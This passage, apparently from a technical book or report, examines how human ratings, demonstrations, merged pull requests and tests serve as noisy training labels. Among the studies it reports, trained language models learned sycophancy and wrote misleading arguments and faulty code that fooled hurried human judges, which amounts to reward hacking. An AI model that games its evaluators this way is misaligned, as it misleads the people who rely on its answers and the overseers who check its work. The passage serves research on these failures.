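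If raters' states instead vary independently around their normal judgement, the effects act like random noise. The framework sets out five testable predictions but does not measure any effect. The predictions would be hard to test with existing data, which usually include the prompts, answers and choices, and often the time, but not the rater's workload, breaks or earlier exposure to disturbing material.

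### Errors that raters share

Many raters make the same errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise early research in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, and sycophancy tended to increase with model size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that longer answers look more helpful and that raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer. A reward model can detect agreement with the user, length and fluency, so it learns the raters' errors.

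Training can exaggerate raters' slight preferences. If 55% of raters prefer the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers, the answers' scores differ by only 0.2. But with a β of 10, a language model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would give the flattering one 88% of the time afterward.

#### More convincing, but no more correct

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes answers better or only more convincing. They used two small language models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions and 250 programming problems. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

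For the questions, the researchers trained one version with a reward model based on careful judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on users' preferences between chatbots. Approval rose by 6 and 9 percentage points for these versions, and by 14 points for the programs. Correctness hardly improved in any case. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the first reward model and from 47% to 70% with the second. The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

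No one rated the programs during training. The researchers had noticed that people usually check a program with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's judgements. It was therefore a good proxy for human judges, and training on it produced programs that satisfied them.

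The experiment used small models and people working quickly without help, so it does not show how large the effect would be for current systems or better-equipped raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that Shapira and co-authors later worked out mathematically when training increases sycophancy. To a first approximation, it does so when the answers a model already gives that endorse the user's view score higher on average than its other answers. A developer can check this before training starts. The GPT-4o update showed that a large company could test a model and still release it to the public with a gap between approval and quality.

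### Values that did not come from raters

A reward model's preferences come partly from the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They compared the scores the models gave to every word in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models already differed in the same way before any preference training.

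The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical comparisons. The difference between Llama and Gemma narrowed with training and had mostly disappeared after about 100,000 comparisons, but the gap between each of them and a third model, Qwen, remained. Another team's two reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

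One-word answers are a narrow test, but the finding means that more careful raters would not remove every unwanted preference. Comparisons constrain a reward model only on the questions they cover, and on other questions its scores may reflect what it learned from its original training text. Developers could look for these gaps by training different starting models on the same comparisons and checking where the resulting reward models' scores disagree.

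### Repairing preference data

Developers who trust people's judgement can try to model each rater separately, for example with Dawid and Skene's method, so that careless raters count for less. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which models that kept individual raters' views did better than majority votes on subjective tasks. The gain for reward models may be small if most errors are random, since training only on unanimous judgements brought almost no improvement in the Meta experiment. Modelling raters separately also requires knowing who gave each rating and having several people judge the same answers, and three judgements per pair cost three times as much as one. The method can't detect an error that all the raters share.

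A reward model can also predict raters' choices better if it receives more information about each answer. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added each answer's length, toxicity and relevance to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. The best AUC rose from below 0.74 to 0.84. Adding these features takes few resources, but the AUC measures agreement with raters, so part of the gain may come from copying their taste for certain lengths or styles. A separate length feature could still be useful if the developer then removed its influence from the score.

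Statistical corrections adjust the training penalty to account for an assumed rate of wrong labels. Wu lists several such methods but does not measure their effects. Swapping 10% of labels at random lowered his reward models' accuracy by only 0.9 points, so even a perfect correction could have recovered little more than that, although it might also have restored the differences between scores. A developer would need to have some pairs judged again to estimate the error rate. These corrections suit random errors much better than a shared preference for flattery, which has no fixed rate and depends on the answer.

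#### Using outcomes that a computer can check

For some tasks, developers can replace ratings with a check of the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Lambert describes this as the newest main stage of training and says it improves performance where such checks exist. Checks don't depend on a rater's taste, but somebody has to write them, and many requests, such as for advice on a difficult conversation, have no checkable answer. A weak check can also approve faulty work, as a hurried rater can. The two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used were objective, but training on them barely increased the number of programs that passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

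Developers can also measure what users do instead of what they say. *CharacterFlywheel* judged each version of its model partly by how many people used it and how much. The most successful updates raised the amount of use by 11–18%, but the seventh version scored 50.5% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. Heavy use can be a poor measure of benefit. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who consulted a chatbot compulsively about everyday decisions, and a measure of engagement would count them as successes.

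#### Rating answers that nobody has rated

The remaining option is to keep collecting judgements on new kinds of answers. At Meta, a reward model trained on data up to November 2024 agreed with raters on 62% of the next batch of comparisons from fixed conversations. After the developers added training data from that batch, agreement rose to 74%. In a separate live test, people used a chatbot trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version 10.6% more than one trained on older prompts. These gains are large, but they depend on keeping up with change, so developers would have to pay for new ratings indefinitely. The tests measured agreement and use, so they do not show that the answers became more accurate.

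To measure accuracy, a developer could send a random sample of answers, including low-scoring ones that the chatbot would normally avoid, to experts with time to check them. This exposes no user to a bad answer, because the experts can judge it before anyone acts on it. The main drawback is the time the experts need. Wen and colleagues consider such careful judgements too expensive for large-scale training, but, as with a lender's random loans, a few hundred would be enough to find out whether the answers people approve of are also correct.

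## Demonstrations and accepted work as training data

Developers also train models on examples of work instead of ratings of it. The examples may be demonstrations, such as recordings of people driving, or finished work that somebody accepted, such as code that a project adopted. In *imitation learning*, the model learns to produce similar work in similar circumstances. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, is an ordinary prediction problem in which the recorded features are what the model can observe and the label is what the demonstrator did. The label is a human decision, and copying it works well only if the recorded features include the reasons for it.

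### Actions without their reasons

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) point out that popular imitation learning methods assume the learner observes everything the expert used to decide. They derive a test that uses a diagram of causes and effects to determine when a learner with different information can still imitate the expert.

Suppose a model learns to drive from video recorded at night by a camera inside the car. The driver can see pedestrians, but they are too dark to make out in the video. The video does show a dashboard light that comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver stops. In 1,000 frames, the driver brakes for 20 pedestrians, for five frames each time.

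| Brake light | Frames | Frames in which the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| On | 100 | 80 |
| Off | 900 | 20 |

The best rule the model can learn from this video is to brake when the light is on. That rule matches the driver in 960 of the 1,000 frames, so the model scores 96% on recorded driving. But when the model drives, the light is off at the start, so the model doesn't brake. Because it doesn't brake, the light never comes on, and the model never brakes for pedestrians.

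The pedestrian is missing from the recorded data, like the steady jobs that the loan officer learned about in conversation. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard in such cases as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. The model needs a better camera, because covering the dashboard would leave it with no sign of the pedestrian, and it would predict a 10% chance of braking in every frame.

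A model can make the same mistake even when the pedestrian is visible. Researchers call this case *causal confusion*. The expert and the learner see the same things, but the learner doesn't know which of them the expert acted on. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) treats the two problems as complementary. Covering the dashboard does help with causal confusion, because the model must then rely on the pedestrian.

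#### When more information makes a model worse

The brake light example comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by also showing the learner the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. Experts often repeat an action for several steps, so the previous action predicts the next one well.

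Models with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match models without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra information made the model better at predicting the expert's moves in recorded games but worse at playing. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a driving simulator. A model given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than a model without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

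As a remedy, they trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then ran versions using different subsets on the task to see which scored best. On the two control tasks, it took tens of trial runs to find the inputs that mattered. These runs are a form of exploration, since the recorded demonstrations could not show which version was right. They tested the remedy only in fairly simple settings.

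Later work has mostly dealt with particular versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses models that repeat the previous action, using a method that needs no trial runs during training. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf sideways or upwards, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion usually occurred with a particular background colour, so the robot could learn to choose the motion by colour instead. After the researchers identified the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. Ratings can cause the same problem, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises experiments in which robots learned the wrong preferences even after large numbers of comparisons.

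Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe causal confusion as a persistent risk because nobody has shown that a remedy for one version works on another. They study a small model that learns from a human operator how to correct a large robot model. Its training label is the operator's action minus the large model's action. They prove that if the small model can see the large model's action, its task becomes equivalent to learning the operator's entire action from scratch.

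If the operator moves an arm 12 mm where the large model chose 10, the small model may learn to predict 12 and subtract whatever the large model chose. When the large model later chooses 30 mm correctly, the small model will subtract 18 and spoil the movement. Guo and colleagues avoid this by hiding the large model's action from the small model. With two hours of human data, their method raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. The 10.0% is for the uncorrected robot, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding the action.

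### Keeping only the samples that pass

A developer can have a model write several answers to each problem, keep those that a person or an automatic check accepts, and train the model on them instead of on human demonstrations. The filter removes failed answers, but it also removes every problem on which no answer succeeded. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, eight attempts have only about an 8% chance of producing an answer to keep. The training data therefore contain mostly problems the model could already solve.

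A filter that checks only the final answer also accepts right answers with wrong reasoning. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It reasons correctly on 400 and gets those right. On the other 600 its reasoning is wrong, but it still picks the right option a quarter of the time. The filter keeps 550 answers, and 150 of them (27%) contain wrong reasoning. On harder questions, where the model most needs to improve, it might reason correctly only 100 times in 1,000, and the share of kept answers with wrong reasoning rises to 69%.

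Repeating the process can narrow the range of methods the model uses. Suppose it uses two methods equally often, whatever the problem, and one passes the check 80% of the time and the other 40%. Among the accepted answers, the better method outnumbers the other by two to one. If the model learns to reproduce that mix, the ratio becomes four to one after the second round and eight to one after the third. After three rounds, the weaker method's share has fallen from 50% to 11%, and the model's pass rate has risen from 60% to 76%. The developer would see steady improvement even if the weaker method was the only one that worked on some rare kind of problem. Keeping the same number of accepted answers for each problem would slow the loss of the weaker method, but it would not restore problems with no accepted answers to the training data.

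### Merged code as training data

Software is a good field for comparing approval with outcomes. A programmer proposes a change to a shared project by submitting a *pull request*, and a *maintainer*, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it. Rejected pull requests usually remain online, so researchers can run the code and see whether it works, whereas a rejected loan application leaves no repayment record to check.

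In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. They discarded most of the pull requests for the reasons below, some of which overlap.

| Reason for discarding | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| No change to the main source code | 38.1% |
| Probably submitted by a bot | 25.1% |
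| Not merged or not approved | 24.5% |
| Original file or change missing | 13.7% |
| Change failed a validity check | 4.1% |

This left about 3.1 million pull requests. The researchers then excluded changes to more than five main source files, shortened or removed very long examples, and kept at most 2,000 pull requests from any project, which reduced the total to 2.0 million. They added the bug report or request that each change addressed and rewrote the change as pieces of text to find and replace. The limits make the data easier to learn from but skew the sample towards small changes. The average number of files changed per pull request fell from 3.0 to 1.7.

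Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, on this collection and then on a smaller set of worked repairs. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades each solution with hidden tests.

| Training | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction-following version of the model | 18.3% |
| Worked repairs only | 17.6% |
| Pull requests prepared in an older way, then worked repairs | 20.4% |
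| Cleaned pull requests in Python, then worked repairs | 27.8% |
| Cleaned pull requests in 12 languages, then worked repairs | 30.6% |

The older preparation used about as much text as the 12-language version, so the amount of data does not explain the difference between them. Some of the gain came from how the researchers presented each change. In the Python version, using the usual line-by-line format lowered the score to 24.4%, and leaving out the linked reports lowered it to 25.7%. These experiments did not compare merged with unmerged changes, so they do not show that the maintainers' approval caused the gain.

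### What a merge measures

A merge is a noisy label even when experts make the decision. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know which were which, and they approved only 68% of the merged human-written ones. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, but maintainers clearly disagree with past decisions fairly often.

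After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Their objections ranged from poor style to not fixing the problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models could not revise their work after feedback, which human programmers normally can. The study therefore shows that maintainers' standards differ from what the tests check, but not how current models would perform.

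#### Who submitted the change

Whether a pull request is merged also depends on who submits it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,059 pull requests from AI agents with 953 from people in the same five projects.

| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among those approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among those not approved | 12% | 61% |
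| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Much of the gap comes from people merging their own work. When human changes were merged without approval, the author did the merging 88% of the time. When only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people. A separate comparison of changes meant to make software faster or use fewer resources found almost the same overall rates, 40% for agents and 79% for people.

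The same code change can receive different labels. In one project, an agent called Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. A training set of merged changes would include the developer's version and exclude Devin's.

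A model given only the code has no direct information about who submitted it, so part of this bias may act like random noise. But if agents' code has a recognisable style, the model can learn to give code in that style lower scores.

#### Whether merged fixes work

Qi and colleagues also reran 30 merged performance fixes by AI agents. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. A merge is therefore weak evidence that a fix works. Of 23 rejected fixes that the researchers reran, six achieved what their authors had claimed. The researchers chose and tested the two groups differently, so comparing them doesn't measure how well maintainers distinguish good fixes from bad ones.

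#### Reviewers who become more approving

The standard behind an approval can also change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their detailed comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

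In the same projects, reviewers' approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so they did not become more lenient in general. Agents' changes stayed about the same size, so easier reviews are unlikely to explain the rise in approval of agents' work. Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably got used to approving this work and inspected it less closely, because reviewers who began approving more also tended to comment less.

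However, better code would also receive more approvals and need fewer comments. The researchers acknowledge that updates during the period may have improved the agents, and that the study did not measure code quality directly. Without such a measure, a developer cannot tell whether later approvals are as reliable as earlier ones.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61.1% required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. When doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human one. These answers fit the lower approval rates that agents had at first, but people can sincerely hold a strict standard and still apply it less carefully as their workload grows.

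### Tests as labels

Developers can keep reviewers' habits out of the labels by using test results, since a test's result doesn't depend on who wrote the code. But programmers usually write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, such tests can be too strict for judging other solutions to the same problem.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks from GitHub. For each task, an agent sees a description of the problem and earns a reward if its solution passes hidden tests from the original pull request. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, looked for two kinds of error:

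- *Correct fixes that the tests reject.* When a model suspected that a check was too strict, it wrote an alternative fix that followed the task description. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected that fix. They found such errors in 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks they judged, or 55%.
- *Wrong fixes that the tests accept.* The researchers counted these only if both models judged the fix wrong and a short program showed that it had broken something that used to work. At least 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing fixes were wrong, and another 37.3% were uncertain.

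The 55% is a share of tasks, not of correct fixes. A test that could reject a correct fix does no harm when the fix it rejects is wrong anyway, which helps explain why METR found few wrongly rejected fixes. The maintainers in its study reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of them. People had also screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests. The audit's verdicts rest partly on AI judgement, but two researchers independently reviewed 45 of the suspect checks and agreed with the models on 33.

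#### How test errors affect training

Zhang and colleagues trained a model by having it attempt each task eight times and comparing the results. In a simplified version, each pass earns 1 point and each failure earns 0, so if two attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two successful attempts more likely, in proportion to their distance above the average (0.75), and the six failures less likely, in proportion to their distance below it (0.25). If all eight attempts fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

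Tests that reject only some correct fixes therefore do more damage than tests that reject every reasonable fix, which mostly waste computing time. In one task, the description asked for a warning that a feature would be withdrawn, but a hidden test required the exact wording of the original warning. All eight attempts added a warning. Four failed only because of the wording, and training rewarded the two that passed because they happened to guess the original sentence.

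Developers often discard tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard. In the original training set, 74% of these tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. Discarding the unsolved tasks therefore removes many errors, but only those that have little influence on training. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the comparisons it could learn from. When the researchers disabled the faulty checks in 20 of those tasks, 30% of the previously unrewarded attempts passed.

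To measure the effect, they trained a model with 9 billion parameters on different sets of 512 tasks and tested it on two benchmarks. The results are averaged over three training runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
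| Audited, with extra tests for wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the same number of original tasks of about the same difficulty. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every run with audited tasks had a larger average gain across both benchmarks than every run with original tasks.

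The extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes and had no clear effect on benchmark scores. Accepting wrong fixes may still do harm. Some wrong fixes also pass the benchmarks' tests, so the scores cannot show whether the model learned to write fewer of them.

### Combining approval and tests

Approval and tests are prone to different errors. Maintainers can object to code that works but is confusing, which tests don't measure, but their decisions also depend on the author, the project and how closely they looked. Test results don't depend on who wrote the code, but tests can fail code over details that nobody specified and pass code with faults that nobody thought to check for. These errors depend on the task, so collecting more attempts at the same tasks does not average them out.

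Requiring both passing tests and reviewer approval helps if the errors in the two labels are independent. Suppose 80 of 100 correct changes and 30 of 100 faulty ones pass the tests, and reviewers approve 70 of the correct changes and 30 of the faulty ones.

| Changes kept for training | Correct | Faulty | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that pass the tests | 80 | 30 | 27% |
| Those that reviewers approve | 70 | 30 | 30% |
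| Those with both, if errors are independent | 56 | 9 | 14% |
| Those with both, if the same faulty changes get past both | 56 | 30 | 35% |

In the last row, requiring both labels is worse than using either alone, because it discards correct changes without removing additional faulty ones. This could happen if reviewers approve whatever passes the tests. All 30 merged fixes that Qi and colleagues reran included changes to tests, yet nine of the fixes brought no clear improvement. The tests would run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they passed there too, so they could not have shown that the fix made a difference.

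The evidence on training with both labels is limited. In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a coding agent on 491 records of successful runs, and it solved 19.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. When they trained the model on merged pull requests first and then on those records, it solved 24.7%. The two sources complemented each other, but the second model also had far more training data, and the experiment did not test whether requiring both labels for the same change would help.

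A developer could measure how much the errors overlap by hiding the test results from reviewers and having them judge a random sample of changes, including some that failed the tests.
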